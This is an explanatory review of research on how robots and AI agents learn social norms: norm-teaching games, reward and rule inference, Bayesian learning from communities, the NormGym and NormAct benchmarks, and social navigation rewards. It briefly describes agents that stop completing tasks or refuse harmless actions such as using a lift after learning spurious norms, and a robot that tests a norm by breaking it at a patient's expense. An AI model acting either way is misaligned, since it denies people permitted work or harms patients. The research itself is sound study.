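A planner or a behaviour tree can follow a norm only if someone has supplied it. Staff can write down some of a ward's norms, but they easily miss prohibitions, and the next ward may have different rules. A robot could instead learn norms from people who teach it, from demonstrations, from watching how a community behaves, or from reprimands.

### The Norm Learning Game

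Malle and colleagues suggest starting with norms from surveys and manuals, then having people correct them. In their Norm Learning Game, a robot receives a task and proposes a plan. Members of the community where it will work then tell it what is wrong with the plan. The game is simulated in text or virtual reality, so the robot's mistakes harm nobody.

Suppose the hospital robot proposes going through the patient room. If it mistook the room for empty, the teacher names the right context and may point out a cue, such as a drawn curtain. If it identified the context correctly but lacks the norm, the teacher adds the norm. If it has the norm but gives it too little weight, the teacher tells it that keeping out of the room matters more than saving time.

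A teacher who only says "not through there" could mean any of these. If the robot wrongly infers a norm against using the room, it will stay out even when the room is empty. In the first version of the game, teachers avoid this ambiguity by choosing from fixed types of feedback. They also tell the robot which context it is in, and they can add only actions from a fixed list.

The game is especially useful for learning prohibitions, because a community that obeys a prohibition gives an observer few violations to learn from. The robot can propose the forbidden action and learn from the feedback that it is forbidden. It can also compare the feedback from all its teachers and ask them about inconsistencies.

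Corrections about force can be harder to use. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot enters a patient's room because the door is open, when it should have announced itself first. The teacher may reply that the announcement is more important. But the robot has to do both in the right order, and giving the announcement a larger number doesn't specify that order. According to the chapter, such cases need something like linear temporal logic.

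### Instructions and evaluations

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) develops an algorithm for this kind of teaching. The algorithm treats the norms of one context as a reward function, which it estimates from instructions that name the action the robot should take and evaluations that grade an action it took or proposed.

People use both instructions and evaluations to teach robots. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, 89.5% of participants mixed the two when teaching a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that teachers choose between them based on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and how much they have come to trust it.

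Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), give the mathematics. The robot has a reward function with adjustable weights w. After each piece of feedback, it solves its MDP with the current weights and chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their values:

π(a | s; w) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The robot stores every instruction it has received and adjusts w to make the instructed actions as probable as possible:

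maximise Π π(a_f | s; w)

The product runs over all stored instructions, and a_f is the action the teacher named in state s. When action a receives an evaluation f, which can be any positive or negative number, the robot adjusts w to reduce −f × log π(a | s; w). This makes the action more probable if f is positive and less probable if f is negative.

Suppose the hospital robot is learning a single weight, the penalty w for entering the patient room, and chooses only between the room and the corridor. On a routine delivery the room is worth 8 − w and the corridor is worth 6, so the robot takes the corridor with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2 − w)). That probability is 0.12 with no penalty and 0.95 with a penalty of 5. An instruction to take the corridor therefore raises w. If all instructions are of this kind, the formula puts no upper limit on w, because a larger penalty always makes the corridor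 slightly more probable.

Suppose the teacher also tells the robot to go through the room on an urgent delivery, where the room is worth 0 − w and the corridor −10. The two instructions are most probable when w is 6, halfway between 2, the smallest penalty that keeps the robot out on routine runs, and 10, the largest that lets it in on urgent ones. Any value between 2 and 10 would fit the instructions, so the 6 doesn't measure how strongly the staff object.

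Hsiung and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers. The robot moved on a grid of 50 cells in five colours and had to learn a reward for each colour, so that it would reach the goal and avoid prohibited cells. Some teachers judged only the latest action and assumed perfect behaviour afterwards. Robots that gave enough weight to future rewards learned from these teachers to reach the goal with few violations.

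Other teachers graded an action by the long-term results of the robot's current policy. With these teachers, robots with a high discount factor reached the goal but committed many violations, while robots with a low one committed few violations but rarely reached the goal. The teacher's grade covered everything the robot was likely to do next, but the learning rule treated it as a grade for the last move.

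Mixing instructions with evaluations of the latest action worked well in most proportions. More instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to increase success, and 70% instruction with 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise. The simulated teachers switched between the two at random. Real teachers may do better, or worse if they contradict one another.

The other 2022 paper improved speed and performance by letting teachers say which rooms are acceptable instead of how to move inside each room. One remark about the patient room then applies to every way into it. In the grid experiment, however, a cell's reward depends only on its colour, so a robot trained this way could learn to avoid a room but not to knock before entering it.

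### Inferring rules instead of rewards

Demonstrations spare people the work of giving feedback, and inverse reinforcement learning can turn them into a reward function. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that this is not enough to make AI systems ethical, and favour a hybrid design that also represents norms explicitly. Drawing on their paper, Malle and colleagues object that a reward function doesn't distinguish a community's norms from people's personal preferences.

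A porter who always takes the corridor may be following a norm, or may just like to chat with colleagues on the way. Watching more porters helps to rule out one person's habits, but many porters may share a preference. Context-sensitive norm inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a separate reward for each norm, also has difficulty telling a norm from a preference if everyone who demonstrates the norm shares that preference.

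Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, propose norm inference, which searches for a formula in linear temporal logic that the demonstrator seems to be trying to satisfy. It looks for formulas that are short and have a low score on this measure:

score(φ) = Viol_φ(demonstrator) − Viol_φ(random behaviour)

Viol_φ is the unweighted form of the violation cost that Kasenberg and Scheutz use for planning (the discounted number of steps one would have to delete). Subtracting the violation cost of random behaviour removes credit for rules that are impossible to break. A hospital robot that cannot fly never violates "do not fly", but neither does one that acts at random, so the formula scores 0. Genetic programming searches for good formulas by repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones so far.

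The score does not separate norms from preferences either. Suppose the demonstrator takes the corridor without stopping, and we compare it with a robot that chooses among its available actions at random. The random robot uses the room on half its deliveries and stays there for two steps per visit on average, so "never be in the room" scores −1 without discounting. It also waits 2.5 times per delivery on average, so "never wait" scores −2.5. The method would rank the rule about waiting above the rule about the room, although the demonstrator was only being quick. Scheutz and Little's method of learning obligations from demonstrations had a similar problem.

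Kasenberg and colleagues tested norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. They assigned a random reward to each cell of a 16-cell grid and let an agent demonstrate the best policy. In many of the 50 trials, an apprentice that followed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They see this as an advantage, because assuming that an agent has norms can help predict its behaviour even when it has none. But a robot that infers norms even from agents that have none cannot tell the staff's rules from their habits.

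The stronger argument for explicit formulas concerns memory. In the paper's main example, a robot should care for an ill person only if the person wants it to. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot has to act on the last signal. The norm has two parts:

- Whenever the person consents, give care at every step until they withdraw consent.
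- Whenever the person withdraws consent, give no care until they consent again.

The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step and whether the person has just consented or withdrawn consent. In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward function from them. The resulting policy took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial.

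Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that representing the behaviour requires adding the person's current preference to the state. The example doesn't quite show this, because the state already includes the robot's last action. After the first signal, a robot that has obeyed the norm can repeat its last action until a new signal arrives and will always be right. A reward for doing so would make this policy optimal.

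The algorithm could not learn such a reward because the experiment assigned rewards only to the six states, not to actions. The robot's choice affects only whether the next state records that it gave care, and does not influence the person's signals. The same action is therefore best in every state, whatever rewards the states have. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time.

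Still, the general argument holds for norms that depend on something the state omits, such as whether the robot has knocked. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knows which part of the past to add to the state practically knows the norm already. Norm inference finds the relevant history along with the norm, using the automaton for each candidate formula. They accept that a neural network with memory might do the same, but people would find it harder to inspect.

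They did not run norm inference on the care scenario. They expect it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complicated. The method also needs a list of relevant facts, such as "the person consents", before it can look for rules about them.

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) use learned rewards to handle disagreement. They combine demonstrations of different norms into one policy and keep a probability distribution over the weights of the rewards, so people can adjust the balance between norms interactively. They tested this on simulated delivery and emergency tasks with conflicting norms.

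### Watching a community

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents learn explicit rules from a whole community. The model extends the Markov game, an MDP with several agents who each have their own reward function. In a norm-augmented Markov game, every agent assumes that the others pursue their own rewards while mostly obeying a shared set of norms. If people keep doing something that seems to go against their interests, a norm may explain it.

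The model has two kinds of norm. A prohibition specifies an action and a result, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation specifies a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted has to clean it within 20 steps.

The agent cannot be sure which norms exist, so it multiplies the cost of each violation by its belief in the norm. Grouped by norm, its reward is

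R′ = R(s, a, s′) − Σᵥ P(v | h) × C(v) × v(h)

P(v | h) is the probability that norm v is in force, given the history h that the agent has seen. C(v) is the cost of violating v, and v(h) is 1 if the agent has violated v and 0 otherwise.

The agent updates its beliefs about the norms with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the earlier probability of each norm by the probability that the others would act as they just did if they were following that norm, then rescales the results. To predict how they would act, it plans from their position and assumes they usually choose actions with high values.

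Suppose a new hospital robot believes with probability 0.05 that there is a norm against using the patient room, with a cost of 5. It knows that its colleagues value quick deliveries as it does. Using the same formula for action probabilities as before, a colleague would take the corridor with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.12 if it doesn't. Each colleague who takes the corridor therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 8:

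| The robot sees | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 |
| One colleague take the corridor | 0.30 |
| A second take the corridor | 0.77 |
| A third take the corridor | 0.96 |
| A fourth go through the room | 0.59 |

How well this separates norms from preferences depends on how well the robot knows what its colleagues want. If they take the corridor because their trolleys stick on the sill of the patient's door, a robot that doesn't know about the sill will reach the same 0.96.

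Adding up the penalty over every possible set of norms takes too long, so agents use one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys a norm once its belief in that norm passes a fixed level. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for a few steps, then draws again. Thresholding discards the probability, as does a system that reports only the most likely context. With a threshold of 0.95, a robot with a belief of 0.77 would go through the room, although the expected penalty of 3.85 makes the corridor the better route.

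The agents also plan in two modes. Most of the time, they ignore obligations and maximise reward minus the costs of prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, they switch to a second mode, in which fulfilling the obligation is the goal and the only costs are those of actions and prohibitions. Further obligations wait in a queue. This keeps planning fast, but an agent cannot foresee obligations, such as having to answer a patient's question after it enters a room.

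### How well agents learn by watching

In the experiments, agents gathered apples beside a river that had to stay clean for the apples to grow back. Three experienced agents followed five norms about property, apples, cleaning and paying the cleaner. A newcomer watched and took part for 300 steps, with 68 candidate norms to consider.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms in that time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare this with the millions of steps that agents need to learn norms by trial and error without a model. The newcomer mainly failed to learn the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, in which its average belief was only 0.4. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

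The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody followed. By the end it believed in 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. With five real norms, that is about 13 beliefs, nine of them false. Some applied to situations that never arose. For example, the agents kept the river clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was badly polluted, and inferred that moving was then forbidden. Others overlapped with real norms, because the newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately. A hospital robot with similar beliefs would break few rules but might refuse to use a lift because nobody had needed it.

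Other experiments studied whole communities, and those with the five norms gathered more apples and dried out fewer fields than those without. In a population where new agents gradually replaced old ones, a prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few people to learn it from. The agents also used sampling and changed their norms every ten steps, which made them abandon obligations partway through.

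Three agents that started with no shared norms eventually agreed on some, without any punishment. Many of these norms served no purpose. When one agent tried out a rule, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rule was a norm. Once they believed this, their built-in aversion to violating norms kept them obeying it.

### Learning from sanctions

A reprimand gives a robot evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it. *NormGym* uses sanctions to test whether agents can learn an unfamiliar norm. It is an MDP with state (s, n*), where s is the situation the agent can see and n* is the community's norm, which is hidden and never changes. The agent sees everyone's actions and sanctions, and each sanction it receives reduces its task reward by a fixed amount.

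Because the norm is part of the state, a robot can gather information by breaking it. Suppose the hospital robot thinks there is an even chance of a norm against using the patient room, with a penalty of 5. On a single delivery, the room is worth 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 points on average, so the robot takes the corridor for 6. With two deliveries to make, it should try the room first. If nobody objects, it can use the room again for 8 points, and if somebody does, it can take the corridor for 6. The two deliveries are then worth 5.5 + 7 = 12.5 points on average, compared with 12 for using the corridor twice. The patient is the one harmed if the norm exists, which is a good reason to want robots that learn from seeing other people reprimanded.

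*NormGym* has 50 norms in four families. Twelve concern access, such as which doors or zones an agent may use, and eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on certain turns. Sixteen set the shape of a queue, and eleven determine who gets shared resources such as seats. *NormGym* uses arbitrary norms so that a language model cannot simply recall them from its training. The earlier benchmark *NormAct* tests familiar norms.

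A newcomer spends 200 steps in a setting such as a café, among other agents that follow simple scripts. At least one of them breaks the norm, and a red cross marks every offender. The newcomer writes down what it believes the norm is and revises this as it goes. It then acts on its final belief in new episodes, some in the same layout and some in an unfamiliar one. Joint success means completing the task without any violations. The shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm, so the newcomer cannot succeed just by taking it.

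| | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task success, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best reinforcement learner | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

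The last row shows that the difficulty is mostly in discovering the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol obeys most norms once it knows them. The human score slightly overstates the gap between people and models, because it is roughly the best of four attempts at each norm, while the models' scores are averages. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, and the researchers kept the best result for each norm.

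The reinforcement learners were deep Q-networks that trained on each norm separately for a million steps. One version completed every task when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% of tasks with the penalties. The penalties seem to have stopped it from completing tasks as well as from violating norms, much as a very large penalty makes the delivery robot refuse deliveries.

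The language models' beliefs improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over 56 steps it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it kept the belief until it was sanctioned itself. *NormGym* sanctions every violation, so one unsanctioned move should have been enough to rule the belief out. Most human participants reported that they relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own violations.

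The models did more than copy the agents around them. In a test of eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, all the other agents also had a habit unrelated to the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learned from the evidence that the language models failed to use. But those agents were given 68 candidate norms that included the right ones, while the language models had to generate the norm themselves. A language model could perhaps propose candidates for a Bayesian learner to test. Training the models directly has helped only slightly. The researchers trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others from the same family. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its joint success from 0 to 13.7%, but it still learned almost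 nothing from watching.

Learning norms in a hospital would be harder in some ways. Staff may frown at a violation instead of marking the offender with a red cross, object hours later, or not notice it at all. The hospital's norms can also change.

Sanctions also stop when supervisors leave, and a learning robot may then go back to using the patient room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, address this with a second model that learns to predict social feedback and supplies rewards when nobody is there to give any. In their simulations, this prevented agents from unlearning what they had been taught. However, the robot could go on penalising itself for breaking a norm that the staff had dropped.

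### When the community's norms are bad

From all four sources, a robot learns what people do, teach or enforce, and people can follow, teach and enforce norms that they should not have. Suppose the porters on a ward usually serve the private rooms first, although patients in the shared rooms are often in more pain. A robot that watches the porters will infer a duty to do the same. It would learn the same duty from sanctions if private patients complain about delays and the others don't. Teachers may also pass on such norms, particularly if the hospital chooses them all from one group or lets a majority decide.

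The custom may not have much support. Each nurse might dislike it but follow it because they believe everyone else approves. It might also be left over from a time when the private rooms held the sickest patients. A robot that adopts the custom makes it harder to change, because the robot's obedience looks like further support. In the earlier calculation, each colleague who followed a norm multiplied a newcomer's odds on that norm by about 8, and a robot colleague would count as much as a human one.

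Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, make a related criticism of methods that learn from existing behaviour, including Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's. That a community behaves in a certain way doesn't mean that it ought to. They add a principle from the philosopher John Rawls called maximin, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. After each action, the agent compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after, and adjusts its own reward by

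F = +ξ if the lowest well-being rose, 0 if it stayed the same, −ξ if it fell

In the experiments, ξ was 0.4, and an agent lost this amount if it could have helped the worst-off agent but chose not to.

Four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. In one scenario, each had its own plot and some plots grew more berries than others. When at least 90% of the agents had adopted the same behaviour, the researchers counted it as a norm. Agents with the fairness rule more often adopted norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry to a neighbour in poor condition when their own health was good. They measured well-being by how long an agent could survive on its current health and berries:

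| Separate plots | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 means equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Part of the improvement may come from the reward settings rather than the fairness rule. The researchers lowered the fair agents' reward for gathering or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 to avoid giving them more reward overall. Both groups earned 0.5 for throwing a berry, so sharing was relatively more attractive to the fair agents even before the fairness rule applied. The worst-off agents also ate only slightly more berries, 4.50 compared with 3.79, and the difference was not statistically significant.

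A larger difference from the hospital is that all four agents had the rule and were forming new norms together. The hospital robot would be one newcomer among people who already have an unfair norm. If it has learned a penalty of 5 for keeping private patients waiting, the fairness rule will not change its behaviour, because helping the worst-off patient first would earn 0.4 instead of losing 0.4, a gain of only 0.8. Raising ξ above 2.5 would make the robot help the worst-off patient first, but it might then also break the privacy norm, which has a penalty of 5, whenever a short cut through an occupied room helped that patient.

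The rule also requires measuring everyone's well-being, which is simple for agents that live on berries but difficult for patients. It does not address norms that are outdated or that most people privately dislike, unless those norms make the worst-off person worse off. Someone also has to choose maximin over other principles. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that ethical principles can conflict, and suggest that future agents use several.

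People can catch some of these problems if they can see what the robot has learned. Staff who read "serve the private rooms first" in a list of inferred rules can delete it, but few would notice it in a table of rewards. Malle and colleagues hope that the Norm Learning Game will lead teachers to reflect on biases and contradictions in their own norms. If the robot asks each nurse separately, it could also find that most of them dislike a custom they all follow. If every teacher sincerely approved of the custom, the robot would find no such contradiction, so the hospital would also have to ask the patients in the shared rooms.

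## Social norms in robot navigation and household tasks

Most research on norms for physical robots is about social navigation, which is how robots move among people. This includes how close they come, which side they pass on and whether they drive between two people who are talking. A common approach is to train a neural network policy with deep reinforcement learning, usually in simulation. The designer encodes the norms as penalties in the reward.

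### A navigation reward and its weights

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a typical reward function with all its weights:

R = R_base + 0.03 × R_prog + 0.0075 × R_rot

R_prog rewards the robot for getting closer to its goal, and R_rot penalises fast turning. R_base depends on what happens in each step of a quarter of a second:

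| Event | R_base |
|---|---|
| The robot hits a person | −0.5 |
| The robot hits an obstacle | −0.05 |
| The gap d to the nearest person is under 0.2 m | −(0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | 1 |
| None of these | 0 |

A robot that drives 10 cm from someone for one second, or four steps, loses 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05 points, the same as for hitting an obstacle. It would have to stay that close for 20 seconds to lose as much as it gains by arriving.

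The reward function has no penalty for time, so the robot hurries mainly because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose at most 0.04 of the reward for reaching the goal by arriving one second later. It would therefore take a one-second detour to avoid spending a second at 10 cm. With a two-second detour it could lose almost 0.08, so it might squeeze past instead.

*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the robot 10 points for arriving and subtracts 20 for hitting a person. The collision penalty is therefore twice the arrival reward, compared with half in the first function.

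Neither function has a term for passing on the correct side or for keeping out of groups. A designer could add one penalty for passing an oncoming person on the wrong side and another for driving between members of a group. The state would then have to include which way people are heading and who is with whom.

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) refines the usual reward terms. It penalises coming too close more heavily at high speed, and penalises a collision less if the robot was not solely responsible. But this reduced penalty is smaller than the penalty for running out of time, so a robot about to run out of time would lose less by letting someone walk into it.

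None of these terms covers the hospital's norm about patient rooms. Under the first function, the robot could drive through an occupied room without any social penalty if it stayed at least 20 cm from the patient.

### Which norms researchers include and measure

*Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than 100 papers on deep reinforcement learning for navigation. All of them reward the robot for reaching its goal and penalise it for collisions and for getting uncomfortably close to people. Some add penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians, crossing a space where people are interacting, or breaking up a group.

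These papers report success more often than compliance with norms. Success rate appears in 65% of the papers and collision rate in 57%, while 30% report the distance between robots and people and 27% report comfort or intrusion. Measures of yielding, queueing, group cohesion and behaviour in lifts appear only once or twice.

Kabir and Mysorewala define comfort as people's perception of safety and ease, and their tables mark 64 of 65 entries as addressing it. Yet 40 of the 65 were tested only in simulation, with no real people to feel comfortable or uncomfortable. The other 25 were also demonstrated on a physical robot, but such demonstrations do not necessarily include asking people what they thought of the robot.

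Common measures of personal space can also hide serious failures. Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Think When It Matters*, report the share of time steps in which a simulated robot is more than 1 m from everyone. These are some of their results for indoor scenes:

| Method | Reached the goal | Hit at least one person | Time steps over 1 m from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* (a shortest-path planner) | 44.8% | 54.8% | 90.4% |
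| Falcon | 56.3% | 41.2% | 89.8% |
| HUMA | 62.1% | 34.5% | 92.3% |

Falcon is a reinforcement learning policy trained with penalties for coming within 2 m of people and for blocking their predicted paths. It hits people less often than A*, which has no such penalties, but scores slightly worse on personal space. The robot spends most of its time far from anyone, so a few bad encounters hardly change the average personal-space score.

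HUMA, Ahmadi and colleagues' own system, uses Falcon's design but hands control to a vision-language model, which processes images and text, after the robot comes too close to people. Part of its advantage came from the simulator pausing while the model ran, which took about 2.4 seconds per call. With more realistic timing, success fell to 56.9% and the collision rate rose to 40.2%, close to Falcon's.

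Results also depend on how the simulated people behave. In *PopNavShift* (2026), changing the simulated pedestrians' behaviour could reverse the ranking of navigation methods. Because the pedestrians were all simulated, the experiment doesn't show which method would do best in a particular hospital.

### Asking people about comfort

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had volunteers meet a robot one at a time and report how comfortable they felt. Comfort had moderate but statistically significant correlations with most measures of the robot's and the person's motion. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a remote-controlled robot in which minimum distance alone was not enough to quantify comfort.

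People may not notice when a robot uses a more sophisticated planner. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) compares two planners with versions that also predict motion two seconds ahead. Volunteers rated their overall comfort and the robot's smoothness, distance and speed, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. The volunteers were young men from a mechanical engineering department who already trusted robots, and each met the robot alone and head-on, so patients on a ward might react differently.

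### A model of discomfort in the reward

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, take their social penalty from behavioural experiments with people. Their agent moves 0.45 m at a time, and its reward for each step before the last is

r = (reduction in distance to the goal) / 0.45 − 1 − 0.5 × Σₖ min(Fₖ / 10.18, 1)

A step straight towards the goal earns 1 and loses 1 for energy, for a total of 0. The last term is the total discomfort the agent causes to the people nearby. The paper prints this term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty, so it has to be subtracted. Arriving earns 500 points, and failing to arrive loses 500.

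The discomfort from one encounter is

F = I_agent × I_person / d²

The distance between them is d. Each I combines a constant, a term for the width of the body, and a term that applies only in the direction the body faces. With the published values, an agent directly in front of a person causes about 1.4 times as much discomfort as one at the same distance directly behind.

This makes the agent's choice of side less arbitrary. In 42 scenarios with one person in the way, the agent passed in front of the person 5 times with the full model and 23 times without the direction term. The researchers also tried weights other than 0.5. At 0 the agent took the shortest path, and at 2 it made detours they considered overly cautious.

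The trade-off depends on the discount factor as well as the weight, because discounting affects how much reward the agent loses by taking a detour. The paper gives the discount factor as 0.9 in the main text and 0.8 in the appendix. For an agent 30 steps from the goal, arriving one step later reduces the discounted reward for arrival by 2.1 points at 0.9, but by only 0.12 at 0.8. The discomfort penalty is at most 0.5 per person per step, so the same weight could produce quite different detours at the two discount factors.

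Thirty students and staff at a university tested Kou and colleagues' system in virtual reality. They took the place of one of the virtual people and rated a virtual agent as it walked past. The system's paths scored 4.21 out of 5 on average, 1.12 points more than the better of two older rule-based methods.

The experiment didn't include another reinforcement learning system, so it doesn't show that this reward is better than a simpler personal-space penalty. The people in the scenes stood still, and a busy corridor would be harder. The appendix describes a score of 5 as "socially considerate and highly rational", so the ratings may reflect efficiency as well as comfort.

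### Adding a learned social cost to a path planner

A robot can also keep its ordinary path planner and add a separate cost for breaking norms. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2025), in *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*, do this with A*, which searches for the cheapest route by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. Their version minimises

travel cost so far + estimated travel cost to come + w × (social cost so far + estimated social cost to come)

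The weight w sets how much the social cost matters. Suppose entering the patient room in the hospital has a social cost of 5. The short route then costs 2 + 5w and the corridor costs 4, so the robot takes the corridor if w is above 0.4, which makes the penalty, 5w, larger than the 2 points the short route saves.

Eirale and colleagues teach the planner to join a queue as follows:

1. They draw an invisible box around the goal and the people in line, with an opening only at the back of the queue. Crossing the box counts as cutting in.
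2. A reinforcement learning agent practises reaching the goal, with a penalty for cutting in.
3. While it practises, it learns two value functions. One includes the goal and the penalty, and it determines the agent's actions. The other predicts only the penalties.
4. They discard the first function and use the second to add costs to the A* planner's map.

The agent needs the first function during training because an agent that only avoided penalties would stay away from the queue. The second function describes the positions of the goal and the people relative to the robot, so it also works on other maps. In the examples, plain A* cut into the queue, while the modified planner went to the back, even on a map much larger than the training map.

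These were demonstrations on grid maps, some made from scenes in a robot simulator, and the paper reports no success rates. The robot knew the exact position of everyone in the queue, and there were no bystanders. Because the researchers drew the box, the agent learned to recognise where a known norm applies but did not learn the norm itself.

Keeping the social cost separate lets a designer change the weight w without changing the planner. But the predicted penalties are based on the behaviour the agent learned with the original weight, so a large change in w could make them inaccurate.

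### Adjusting norms while the robot runs

A reinforcement learning policy with fixed penalty weights needs retraining whenever a hospital wants its robots to keep a greater distance from people. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed weights with four settings that staff could change at any time. The settings control personal distance, passing side, yielding and respect for groups, and each ranges from −1 to +1.

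The system uses a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with a random path and removes the noise step by step. It learned from paths that another planner had chosen by minimising penalties for breaking norms. For most norms, the setting changed the size of the zone in which a penalty applied, from 0.5 m at −1 to 3.7 m at +1. Each example varied only one setting.

To follow several settings at once, the system combines the network's noise estimates. With the values used in the experiments, the formula comes to

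ε̂ = ε(scene) + Σᵢ wᵢ × [ε(scene, settingᵢ) − ε(scene)]

Each bracket is the change one setting makes to the estimate for the scene. The weights wᵢ always add up to 5, divided equally among the nonzero settings. A separate optimiser then adjusts the path to fit the robot's physical limits and tries to keep it clear of obstacles. If it finds no acceptable path, the robot stops.

Schaible and colleagues tested the settings in 500 simulated scenes. For passing side, +1 in this table means always following the right-hand convention and −1 means always following the left-hand one:

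| Settings | Average distance to nearest person | Passing side | Time spent cutting people off | Time spent splitting groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 2.38 m | +0.07 | 2.31% | 17.97% |
| Distance at +1 | 3.28 m | +0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Passing side at +1 | 2.59 m | +0.76 | 1.10% | 8.83% |
| Yielding at +1 | 2.44 m | −0.06 | 0.58% | 10.62% |
| Groups at +1 | 2.42 m | +0.02 | 1.18% | 7.54% |
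| All four at +1 | 2.87 m | +0.41 | 0.18% | 0.97% |

The settings work, but they do not each control a separate norm. Raising the distance setting stopped the robot from splitting groups, while the group setting still left it between group members 7.54% of the time. The network has to infer group membership from people's positions and movements.

With all four settings at +1, each gets a weight of 1.25 instead of 5, which may be why the robot follows the passing convention less consistently. Settings can also conflict. With distance at −1 and groups at +1, the robot spent 17.23% of its time splitting groups, almost as much as with every setting at 0. The system has no ranking of norms to resolve such conflicts.

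With all settings at 0, the robot reached its goal in 99% of 500 other scenes with random crowds. Varying the distance setting produced better combinations of speed and personal space than any of the ten fixed planners used for comparison. The simulated pedestrians reacted to one another but not to the robot. The researchers also demonstrated different settings on a physical robot but did not ask people to rate it.

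A hospital could raise the distance setting on a ward with frail patients and lower it in a service corridor, but somebody would have to make that choice because the system doesn't select its own settings. None of the four settings would keep the robot out of a patient's room.

To follow norms about places, a robot needs information about the building or street. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot for keeping clear of areas people consider off limits, such as lawns and roads where there is no crossing. Annotators marked acceptable areas in images to produce 1.2 million training examples. In simulation, the system scored 82.5% and 82.9% on two measures of compliance, compared with 36.1% and 36.6% for the best earlier system. A hospital could mark patient rooms in the same way, but the marks would have to change whenever a patient arrived or left.

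### Household tasks with an unstated norm

Language models and vision-language models contain a lot of information about social norms, so a robot that plans with one might not need a designer to list the norms. *NormAct* tests this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, the agent can reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it.

Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned each task with three levels of guidance. They received only the goal, the goal with a general reminder such as "please follow traffic rules", or the goal with the specific norm:

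| Guidance | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Category of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific norm | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. In 779 of the 1,650 trials (47%), they reached it but broke the norm.

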